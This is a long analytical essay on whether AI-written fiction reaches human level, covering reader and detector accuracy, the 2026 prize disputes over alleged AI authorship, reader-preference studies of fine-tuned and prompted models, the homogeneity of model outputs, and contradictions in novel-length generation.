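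Longer text is not always easier to identify. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, readers correctly identified 76% of answers to open questions, but the odds of a correct judgement fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate the odds would halve every 11 words, so the pattern can't continue far beyond short answers. Perhaps people rarely write much in a questionnaire, so the longer human answers looked suspicious.

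How well people can tell model text from human text also depends on the subject. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* reports that readers correctly identified 154 of 160 answers by specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, an overall accuracy of 83%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human news articles from those of any of six models. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged whether a human or a model had written justifications for moral and other choices, and their accuracy was above chance but below 75%.

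Selecting the best output can change whether readers can tell machine text from human text, even when the model stays the same. In one experiment, readers could not tell machine poems from human ones when a person had picked the best machine poem, but they could when the researchers picked one at random.

Readers in all these tests are told that some texts may come from a machine, but ordinary readers get no such warning. In an experiment on personal messages, people who were not told about AI showed no suspicion, even though 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. A text could therefore easily pass as human in someone's inbox but fail in a laboratory. Suspicion also leads readers to misjudge human writing. In Russell and colleagues' research, inexperienced readers judged about half the human articles to be machine-written.

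### Detection software and two prizes

Many people now use detection software. Some programs measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. In the tests by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 2% of human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 85% of machine articles overall but only 47% of those that o1-pro wrote to avoid the clues readers used. Binoculars, a free program, caught 7% of the same o1-pro articles.

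Pangram's error rate of 2% comes from 3 mistakes on 150 articles, so the true rate for such articles could be from about 0.4% to 5.7%. The rate may differ for literary fiction from other countries. How much to trust a flag also depends on how common machine text is. If a detector catches 98% of machine texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, about 72% of flagged texts will be by machines when one text in 20 is. When one in 100 is, only 33% of flagged texts will be by machines, so most flags will be wrong.

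In two disputes in 2026, detectors flagged writing as AI-generated and the authors denied using AI. One concerned the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose judges chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries. The magazine Granta published the winning stories in May, and readers soon alleged that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, was machine-written. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that the detector Pangram classed the whole story as AI-written and two other winning stories, by John Edward DeMicoli and Sharon Aruparayil, as likely AI-written. Aruparayil denied it. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said the writers had stated that they used no AI. Deccan Herald's *AI writing debate* reports that the foundation did not use detectors in judging because giving them unpublished work raised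 concerns about consent and artistic ownership.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, and it answered that a human had almost certainly not written the story unaided. Its answer is weak evidence. When Russell and colleagues prompted two OpenAI models to detect machine-written articles, the best setup missed 22% of them and wrongly flagged about 11% of human ones. Claude may do better, but its explanation, however fluent, doesn't show how often it is wrong.

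The foundation then reviewed drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. It concluded that none of the winning writers had used AI to create their stories, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), and named Nazir the overall winner. Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

The second dispute began after Simbarashe Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October for "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had classed the whole story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse.

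The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the journal that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator also examined the metadata of his drafts (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*). The organisers did not rely on detection software for their findings. On 11 November they announced that the award stood and that they considered "the matter closed" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize Clears Zimbabwean Author of AI Writing Allegations*).

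People have also argued about whether detectors are biased. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), the writer ML Kejera calls them unreliable and biased against people who don't write standard English. Kundizeza pointed out that nearly all the major accusations of the past year had been against authors who weren't white. Vara said Pangram rated every earlier Caine winner she had checked as fully human-written. Her comparison suggests Pangram doesn't flag African fiction in general, but it can't show whether a particular flag is right.

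In both disputes, the organisers found that a person had written the story, so neither shows a machine fooling a jury. If they are right, Pangram and many confident readers mistook human writing for machine writing. Drafts and interviews are better for resolving such cases because they are evidence of how somebody wrote the text. The Caine Prize's 2027 rules bar AI-generated text, even if a person has edited it, and require the writer's consent before anyone runs a story through a detector (Entangled Text, *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban*, 2026).

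### A standard that moves with its readers

Weisberg says that people familiar with AI recognise its habits, such as frequent dashes and sentences built on "not only X but also Y". Someone who read a GPT-4 story in 2023 may not have known that these were clues, but might recognise the same story as AI-written in 2026. This may partly explain why readers did 12 points better in the third study than in the second, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

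Models also change, and what readers have learned about one may mislead them about the next. The experienced reader who did badly on the set with Claude's text had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of typical AI words. The reader fooled by o1-pro had learned from models that wrote more formally. Fine-tuning a model on a particular author's work could also remove the habits readers recognize.

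A claim that nobody can tell machine text from human text can become false as readers learn to recognize a model's writing, then true again when a new model's writing is harder to recognize. Claims about what models can't do usually stay false once they become false. A claim that readers can't tell the difference should therefore include the date when the readers were tested, as well as the date of the model.

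Writing can be recognisable without being bad. Anyone who has read a lot of Dickens can probably identify a page of his, and nobody counts that against him. Similarly, calling an article's expert Sarah can suggest that a machine wrote it without making the article worse. But some clues are real faults. Russell and colleagues' experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and originality in 24%, often complaining that machine text was safe and dull. A critic who recognises a machine-written story should therefore say what gave it away, because a dull plot matters more than a name an editor could change in seconds.

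## Human-level as good enough for readers to prefer

Under another definition, a machine's text is "human-level" if readers like it at least as much as a person's, regardless of who they think wrote it. A reader can recognise a machine's story and still enjoy it more. Researchers usually test this by blind pairwise comparison, and the machine meets the standard if readers choose its text at least half the time.

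Whoever runs such a test must choose who writes the human texts. An average adult, a working professional and a Nobel laureate set very different standards, and a machine may beat the first while losing badly to the other two. Using only the best human texts raises the standard further. A test against the Commonwealth Short Story Prize winners, for example, would compare one machine draft with the best of thousands of human attempts.

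The researcher also has to decide who judges. A magazine editor and someone who reads two novels a year may want different things in a story. The claim "Readers preferred the machine's story" leaves out both choices. In the largest careful experiment on literary prose, two groups of readers judged the same excerpts, and one preferred the machine's while the other preferred the human ones.

### How the verdict changed

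Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, has compared machine writing with professional writing several times. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), he and several colleagues had creative writers apply 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to short stories. Stories by 2023 models passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by professionals did. However, these tests don't measure preference, since a reader may love a story that fails half of them.

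Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested readers' preferences directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from well-known American MFA programmes (the Master of Fine Arts is the usual advanced degree in creative writing), to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to recreate. They were paid $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, which made 150 human excerpts.

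GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 of the 150 machine excerpts from the same instructions and samples. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of the authors, all living, on that author's books. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human excerpts for that author.

Two groups judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written them. The 28 writers were the expert readers, but they never judged their own work. The 516 general readers had college degrees and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Three experts judged each pair, along with 19 general readers if the pair had a prompted excerpt or 21 if it had a fine-tuned one. For writing quality, readers saw only the two excerpts and chose the better written. For style, they also saw the original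 author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. They made 10,920 judgments in all.

### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose a reader picks the machine's text with probability p. The odds of picking it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of picking the human text are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second:

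OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Solving for p gives the chance that the machine wins:

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means the machine wins 74% of the time, and a ratio of 1.87 means 58%. Both match the probabilities Chakrabarty and colleagues give. Reading 8.16 as ordinary odds would wrongly give 89%. The last column below applies the formula to all eight results.

| Machine text | Readers | Question | Odds ratio | Chance that a reader picks the machine |
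|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | Experts | Style | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General | Quality | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted | General | Style | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | Quality | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | Style | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General | Quality | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | General | Style | 16.65 | 80% |

For prompted text, the experts picked the human excerpt about two and a half to three times as often as the machine's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe these results as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but that figure is the odds ratio.

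The experts clearly rejected the prompted excerpts. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, they preferred the machine's excerpt in only about 35% of quality judgments. They favoured the fine-tuned excerpts, but much less strongly. The interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%, which suggests that the experts liked these excerpts at least as much as those by their fellow writers.

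### Why a second paper gives a larger figure

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) describe the same 28 experts but report that the experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted. The odds ratio of 0.13 implies a preference rate of about 73.5%.

The lower figure is the share of individual judgments that favored the human text. For the higher one, Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the pairs in which most of the three experts preferred the human text. Majority voting exaggerates a lead, as it did for the readers who spotted machine-written articles. If each expert picks the human text with probability q and the three choose independently, the human text wins the vote with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is about 83% when q is 73.5%.

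The same calculation works for most of the other expert results.

| Experts' verdict | Share of single judgments | Expected majority if experts choose independently | Reported majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality: human preferred | 73% | 83% | 82.7% |
| Prompted, style: human preferred | 71% | 80% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuned, quality: machine preferred | 58% | 62% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned, style: machine preferred | 74% | 83% | 81.1% |

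The exception is the style comparison for prompted text, where voting added almost nothing. The three experts don't choose independently, because a clumsy excerpt puts off all of them, and the more they agree, the less a vote adds. The close match in the other rows is therefore partly luck. Neither paper is wrong, but people who quote the 82.7% should say that it counts pairs decided by vote, because a single expert was less likely than that to choose the human text.

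The results for general readers differ more between the papers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 131 general readers, five to a pair, and write in their abstract that they "consistently preferred AI writing". For prompted text, the majority of the five preferred the quality of the AI excerpt in 56% of 150 pairs. A result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in six if the readers had no preference. On style, they slightly favoured the human excerpts. The word "consistently" is therefore accurate only for the fine-tuned text. The larger group of 516 provides much better evidence that general readers prefer the quality of prompted text.

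### When readers hardly agree

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the general readers. Two experts judging the same pair would agree about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance. Two general readers would agree about 55% of the time, compared with 51% by chance.

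So whether a general reader picked the machine's excerpt depended very little on which pair they saw. At least two explanations would fit both this and the machine's 57% win rate. Nearly everyone may be close to indifferent, with a slight lean towards the machine's writing. Or 57% of readers may like its style and always pick it, while the other 43% strongly dislike it and never do. Readers would agree little on any one pair in either case. The difference would matter a great deal to a publisher, because in the second case many readers would be loyal customers for machine-written books and many others would never buy one.

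Each general reader made about 18 judgments on average, so checking whether the same people kept choosing the machine could help separate the two. Until someone does, the 57% is an average across the group, and we can infer little from it about any one reader or excerpt. The figure would also be higher if we counted the majority vote on each pair instead of individual judgments. If 19 readers voted independently on every pair, each with a 57% chance of choosing the machine, it would win the majority on about three quarters of the pairs. A headline could then report that readers preferred the machine's text three times out of four, even though their individual preferences were the same.

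The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One of them complained that the sentences were "so unbearably long" in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, particular images and whether the excerpt explained too much. One expert objected that a machine-written excerpt imitating Junot Díaz told readers exactly what to conclude.

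The experts' agreement doesn't prove they were right, because people who went through similar courses will share tastes as well as skills. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that the "homogenizing voice of AI" was no different from the homogenizing impulse of MFA programmes. The writers also judged excerpts by people with similar training, which may have favoured the human excerpts when the models were only prompted.

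Which group matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that no public model can write a story a literary magazine would accept, the experts are closer to the magazine's editors. The general readers are closer to the people who buy most novels. Critics and enthusiasts could both make true claims about the prompted models of 2024, since trained writers found the prose worse and ordinary educated readers liked it slightly better.

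### What fine-tuning changed

To train the models, the researchers bought each author's ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, and the researchers then trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages. This training excluded the passage that the human writers had recreated. That passage may still have been in GPT-4o's pre-training data, but the researchers checked the output for copied text.

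Among experts, GPT-4o's excerpts won 12% of the majority votes on quality when the model was only prompted and 62% after it was fine-tuned. The improvement did not require a new generation of models. A claim in 2024 that GPT-4o could not produce literary prose that trained writers would prefer would have been wrong even then, at least for short imitations, unless it was limited to GPT-4o with a prompt.

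Across the 30 authors, there was almost no relation between the size of the collection a model learned from and how often readers preferred its text. Tony Tulathimutte had written two books, while Haruki Murakami's model learned from 22. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words would have cost a median of $81 per author, while the MFA writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a book.

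Overall, readers preferred the quality of the machine's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result didn't come from a few lucky excerpts. But there was only one machine excerpt per author, so the count can't establish that a model trained on Han Kang's books would regularly beat MFA writers. It also can't establish that experts would prefer the model to them, because it pools both groups of readers, and general readers made seven of every eight judgments.

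Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder to detect. A text counted as machine-written if the detector's score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Pangram caught 97% of the prompted excerpts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%). GPTZero caught 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any human excerpt. With so few fine-tuned excerpts, Pangram's true detection rate for such text could be as high as about 17%, but it would still miss most of it. A clean result from Pangram is therefore good evidence that nobody pasted in the output of an ordinary chatbot of that period, but it does little to rule out a fine-tuned model.

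Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed habits typical of machine writing, especially clichés. Some evidence supports this. Experts were less likely to prefer prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as more machine-like, and that relationship mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. To count clichés, the researchers had a Claude model list possible ones and kept only those that two of the researchers independently accepted. But the density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, and all three style features they measured together accounted for about a quarter. Fewer clichés probably helped, but most of the improvement remains unexplained.

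One possibility is that the models had learned each author's voice. Three experts preferred a fine-tuned excerpt in the style of Tulathimutte, which was cruder and funnier than ordinary GPT-4o prose, and two of them praised its narrative voice. A less interesting possibility is that editing helped. The researchers ran the fine-tuned excerpts through GPT-4o again to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, and generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the required content. These repairs are a fair part of elicitation, but the human writers had no such help.

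### The people the machine beat

The researchers compared the fine-tuned models' excerpts with excerpts by writers aged 25 to 35 at the start of their careers. They avoided using original passages by authors such as Rushdie and Atwood because readers might recognise a famous passage or find it online. Some of the early-career writers have since won fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers, so they were much stronger than the Reddit users whose stories GPT-3 had matched. But they were writing in somebody else's style for a fixed fee.

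Imitating another author is an odd test of a novelist. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be very good mimics and that people may not do their best work for money. The writers could take as long as they liked, but one said afterwards that they had limited time and had treated the task partly as paid labour. The fine-tuned models had also been trained on the author's collected books, while the writers were given 20 excerpts in their instructions. Many writers probably knew more of the books than that, since they could choose which authors to imitate.

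The task left out much of what makes fiction difficult, because the instructions supplied the characters and events, and 450 words leave little room for a plot. Choosing what to write about is a large part of a writer's job. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that handling the same content in different words still takes judgment, sentence by sentence. That seems right, and it makes the experiment a good test of prose, though not of whether the model could have thought of the scene.

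The result surprised several of the experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 afterwards and showed them machine excerpts they had preferred. One described the machine as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony", and hadn't thought AI could do that. Another worried that they had chosen what was easy to read over what was new. Several now said that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it. As a standard for the text, this has the same problem as Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for felt emotion, because readers can't check it on the page, though it may be a sincere view of why people write.

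### Two tests that anyone could take

In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson in which readers chose between human and machine passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the machine's writing, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. According to the essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a version of each human passage in its own voice, and readers compared five pairs. They split evenly over the literary pair, which used a human passage from Cormac McCarthy's novel *Blood Meridian*.

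The 86,000 participants selected themselves by opening a newspaper's quiz about AI. If they had been chosen at random, the 54% would be accurate to within about a third of a percentage point. Adding more participants of the same kind wouldn't correct for the self-selection or for having only five pairs. Five other passages could easily have moved the result by more than the four points separating 54% from an even split.

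The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, pointed out that AI had also selected the human passages, that not all of them were especially good, and that many readers of modern American poetry would recognise one immediately. Weak human passages would help the AI, although readers' recognition of a passage could help the human side. Claude was also shown the human passage it was competing with, so it didn't have to find a subject. FlowingData (2026) added that short, isolated passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long, and guessed that longer ones would favour people.

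Everyone who took the quiz also knew that a machine had written one passage in each pair. People tend to mark down writing they believe is machine-made, so some may have tried to identify the human passage and voted for it. The 54% may therefore reflect guesses as well as taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the quiz independently supports their findings, but it can support only one of them. The 54% should be compared with the 57% that general readers gave prompted text, because Claude had no fine-tuning and the public judged the results.

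The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a smaller test on his blog in August 2025. Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence, who have together sold about 15 million books, each wrote one story, and ChatGPT wrote four. The stories were about 350 words long, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Readers rated each story's quality and said whether they thought a person had written it. The instructions to ChatGPT were brief. For one story, Lawrence recalled asking for roughly 350 words of fantasy about a demon, in a modern setting and a more literary style.

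Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reported with some dismay that the machine's stories got a higher average rating than the human authors' stories, and that one of them got the highest rating of all. One of the human authors took the test, got four of five guesses wrong and listed two machine stories as the best. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reported that three of four readers had preferred AI. Lawrence's account doesn't support that figure, because he compared average ratings of single stories, and a story can have a slightly higher average without three quarters of readers preferring it.

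Lawrence said the test was not scientifically rigorous. About 3,000 people voted on who wrote the first story, but only 1,129 rated the eighth, so the stories had different audiences, and the readers who stayed may have been easier to please. Most voters followed a fantasy novelist's blog. They also guessed at authorship while they rated, and a large majority wrongly guessed that a machine wrote Wurts's story, which may have lowered her rating.

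The human authors were at a disadvantage too, because they write long novels and a 350-word story is a different craft. Lawrence chose that length deliberately. He expected people to win completely at novella length, which would teach him nothing about where machines start to compete. The choice was sensible for that purpose, but the result does not settle how machines compare on novels. His first test, two years earlier, had compared ChatGPT 4 with four authors. In *So ... is AI writing any good?*, Lawrence (2025) recalled that two of that test's three top-rated pieces were machine-written, although he judged that the human authors had done better overall.

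A story can win a comparison like this without being good. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a review of the stories, describes one of ChatGPT's as competent and well constructed but rather boring, and rates the human authors' work no better. If both texts are weak, a preference shows only which weakness readers mind less. A critic can be right that ChatGPT's demon story is dull even if readers rated it above a bestselling novelist's.

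### What this tells us about the models of 2026

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 20 points below GPT-5, which is itself more than a year old. Lawrence and the Times used newer models, but their judges were members of the public, not experts. The experts' rejection of prompted prose is therefore weak evidence of what they would think of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra today. The experts slightly preferred fine-tuned prose, and developers' newer models can probably match that result with the same training, unless readers have become harder to please.

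Repeating the expert half of the experiment would be cheap. The 150 human excerpts and the instructions already exist. The researchers paid experts $75 for every ten quality judgments, so three judgments on each of 150 new pairs would cost $3,375. Anyone repeating it should first check that the newer models weren't trained on the published excerpts, and should include the 2024 machine excerpts again. If the experts now liked those less than before, we would know that the readers had changed as well as the models.

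## Human-level across many texts and at full length

Tests of reader preference mostly compare single short passages. A model can win every comparison and still fall short of a working writer, who has to produce many different stories and keep a long one coherent.

Researchers use the term homogeneity for the similarity of many machine outputs to one another, whatever the quality of each. Suppose a thousand people each ask a model for a story, and each receives an excellent one about a woman who clears out her dead father's workshop and finds a box of letters he never sent. Each reader prefers it to a professional's story, so the model wins all thousand comparisons. But an editor who collects the stories can print only one, because they are so alike. Someone who reads only one story can't notice this fault.

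A model can repeat plots without copying anything. Suppose a plot depends on five choices, such as who has died and what the heroine finds, with ten options for each. If writers choose evenly and independently, the chance that two stories match on all five choices is 1 in 100,000, and a thousand stories will contain about five matching pairs. If a model picks the same option 90% of the time for each choice, two of its stories will match about 35% of the time, and a thousand stories will contain about 175,000 matching pairs. Real writers also prefer some options to others, so showing that models repeat themselves more than people do requires measuring both.

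### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, measured how similar different companies' models are and whether the similarity has grown. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, on two sets of prompts. The first set covered ten objects and came from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people think of original uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The second, Infinity-Chat100, has 100 open-ended requests from real users.

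An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two models' answers to the same prompt, with embeddings x and y, Patel and colleagues calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − cos(x, y)

A smaller distance means more similar answers. They compared only models from different providers and averaged each pair's distances over all the prompts in a set.

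Patel and colleagues put the 27 months in which the models came out in order and divided them into nine bins of three. They compared models within each bin and fitted a straight line to the distances across the bins. Because some providers had released many more models than others, the researchers repeated the fit 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each bin. The line sloped downwards every time for both sets of prompts.

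| Prompts | Slope per bin | Change over eight steps | Average distance, first bin to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | −0.01385 | −0.111 | About 0.50 to below 0.40 |
| Infinity-Chat100 | −0.00167 | −0.013 | About 0.34 to just above 0.32 |

The slopes fit the reported averages. The distance fell by about 22% on the uses test but by only about 4% on real users' requests, mostly among models from 2025 onwards. The second result is closer to how people use these systems. Neither slope is a yearly rate, because the bins cover unequal stretches of time.

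The larger fall is less certain than it might seem from 1,000 repetitions, because they varied the models but not the prompts. One or two of the ten objects could account for much of the fall. Patel and colleagues also used a single embedding model and embedded each list of uses as a whole. If newer models write longer lists or format them similarly, their embeddings may be closer together even if their ideas are no more alike.

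The study can't show how much any one model repeats itself, which is what matters to the thousand readers, because each model answered each prompt only once. It also has no human answers for comparison. Patel and colleagues say their findings suggest that models are becoming less creative, but two models might give more similar answers because both have improved.

### Repetition within one model

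The requests in Infinity-Chat100 come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Patel and colleagues report that this study found that individual models repeated themselves and different models gave similar answers. They also cite studies that did include people, in which models scored at least as well as people on standard creativity tests but were much less varied as a group. In one test that asks for unrelated words, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' sets of answers.

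*Echoes in AI* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS, comes closest to the thought experiment. According to the summary in Wilkens's *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), plot elements recur across machine stories but rarely across human ones. A plagiarism check would probably miss this. *StoryScope* (2026) made 50,672 comparisons between machine stories and the human stories behind their prompts, and flagged only 0.70% for overlapping wording. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

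Wilkens also tested whether a better prompt gives more varied fiction. He asked GPT-5 for the first chapters of novels in three genres, using either a one-line prompt or a longer one. The longer prompt told the model to plan the chapter and write to a high literary standard, and included a short biography of an imaginary author modelled on a real one. He then measured how similar the chapters in each group were to one another, so a higher number in the table means less variety.

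| Genre | Human novels | GPT-5, one-line prompt | GPT-5, prompt with biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted for or winning major prizes | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

Wilkens concludes that the chapters written from biographies are more varied than human novels. But he averaged each human novel's embedding over the whole book, while each machine text was one chapter. Averaging smooths out whatever is unusual about a particular chapter, so whole novels may look more alike than their openings would. He checked that a novel's opening resembles the rest of the book more than novels in the same genre resemble one another, but that check doesn't measure how similar the openings are to each other. A better comparison would use only the first chapter of each human novel.

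The comparison between the two prompts doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that some of the sameness comes from using a one-line prompt to ask for a novel. Much of the extra variety probably came from the biographies. Chapters that shared a biography had a similarity of 0.71, higher than chapters from the one-line prompt. Getting a thousand different stories may therefore require supplying many different imaginary authors. That needn't be expensive, since GPT-5 wrote these biographies and all 3,800 chapters in the project cost about $200. However, Wilkens tried the longer prompt on only one model, and Patel and colleagues cite work suggesting that prompting alone can't prevent homogeneity.

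### How predictable the sentences are

Many small, safe choices could make stories alike. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, looked for such choices sentence by sentence in New Yorker stories from 2010 to 2019 and stories by skilled writers in workshops. Sui gave each of 28 models a story up to some point and had it write the next sentence, with the same number of tokens as the author's. Sui then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log p, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal.

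The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising to a model as its own. The gap was wider for New Yorker stories than for workshop stories, and wider for post-trained models than for their base models.

Part of the gap comes from the method. A model draws its sentence from its own probabilities, so it will usually give that sentence a high probability. Sui tries to correct for this by subtracting how likely each sentence would be without the story before it. That can't remove the whole advantage, because the model used the story to write its sentence. Sui also had a separate model score both sentences and reports that the results support the design, which is better evidence. The wider gap after post-training is harder to attribute to the method, since base models scored their own sentences too.

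"Uncertainty" here means how hard the words are to predict, so random words would have a lot of it. Sui found that more uncertainty was associated with higher quality, but with diminishing returns at the extremes. All 28 models have publicly available parameters, so the leading closed models may differ.

The sameness can also extend over years of work. Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, followed 412 people who wrote academic abstracts, blog posts or news over at least five years, and had models write matching texts on the same topics. The human texts shifted more in meaning from year to year than the models' texts in 75% to 85% of the pairs, depending on the model, but the models' vocabulary usually shifted more. Giving the models summaries of their earlier work made little difference to the result for meaning. The models were older and mostly small,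 such as GPT-4o mini, and none of the texts were fiction. Still, the result suggests that varied wording is not a reliable sign of varied content.

### What goes wrong as a story gets longer

A novelist also has to keep each new page consistent with all the earlier ones. A story that establishes 100 facts has 4,950 pairs of facts that could conflict, and a novel that establishes 1,000 has 499,500.

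Some models can't produce a usable text of the right length, so they fail before consistency becomes the main problem. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o wrote 1,241 on average, while GPT-5 wrote 9,050. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that LongWriter-Zero-32B, an open model trained to write long texts, writes about 10,000 words even when asked for 2,000, and that 58% of the lines in a typical long story it writes repeat earlier ones word for word.

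Newer open models get stuck in such loops less often at normal temperature, according to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026). In a test of eight models, a rule against repetition reduced the loops without raising the writing's quality ratings. Research on machine fiction can miss these failures. For example, *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) analysed four-chapter stories but left out some models because their text broke off, repeated itself or switched languages.

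David Corn, a journalist at Mother Jones, encountered a milder form of the problem in 2026. He gave Claude a premise and asked for a novel, and it produced fifteen chapters totalling 6,000 words. When he said that was too short, it wrote about 48,000 words in 41 chapters. Corn judged that the novel "isn't so bad", though he is only one reader and knew that Claude had written it.

Models that can write full-length texts start to contradict themselves, mostly about small facts and the order of events. Li and colleagues used a language model instead of human readers to count these errors. When a story contradicted itself about a date or time, the original fact appeared on average 23% of the way through and the conflicting one at 49%. GPT-5 did best, with about one detected error per eleven stories.

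Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories, and their judge found 550. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but they may have been rushing, since they got through all 200 stories in two days for $1 each. If careful readers also miss most contradictions, models' stories could contain many of them and still do well in a test of what readers enjoy.

### From 10,000 words to 100,000

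Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, tested stories up to the length of a novel. A model judge that reads a whole novel lists only some of its contradictions, so the error rate seems to fall as stories get longer. With an early version of their system, the apparent rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar proportion between 50,000 and 100,000. To correct for this, they had the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them.

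The study compared two ways of helping a model remember its story as it writes one chapter at a time. In the first, the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. In the second, it keeps a record of each character's situation, past events and unfinished plot threads, and can search or reread earlier chapters. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
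|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With summaries, GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate rose by 41% between the shortest and longest stories, but with records it rose by only 6%. A summary tends to omit details that seemed minor when the model wrote it, such as which hand a character injured, and the model then gets them wrong in a later chapter. In another test, on 20,000-word stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made more errors without the record, especially timeline errors and unresolved plot threads. It also made more errors when it couldn't search, reread or correct earlier chapters, most noticeably in factual details.

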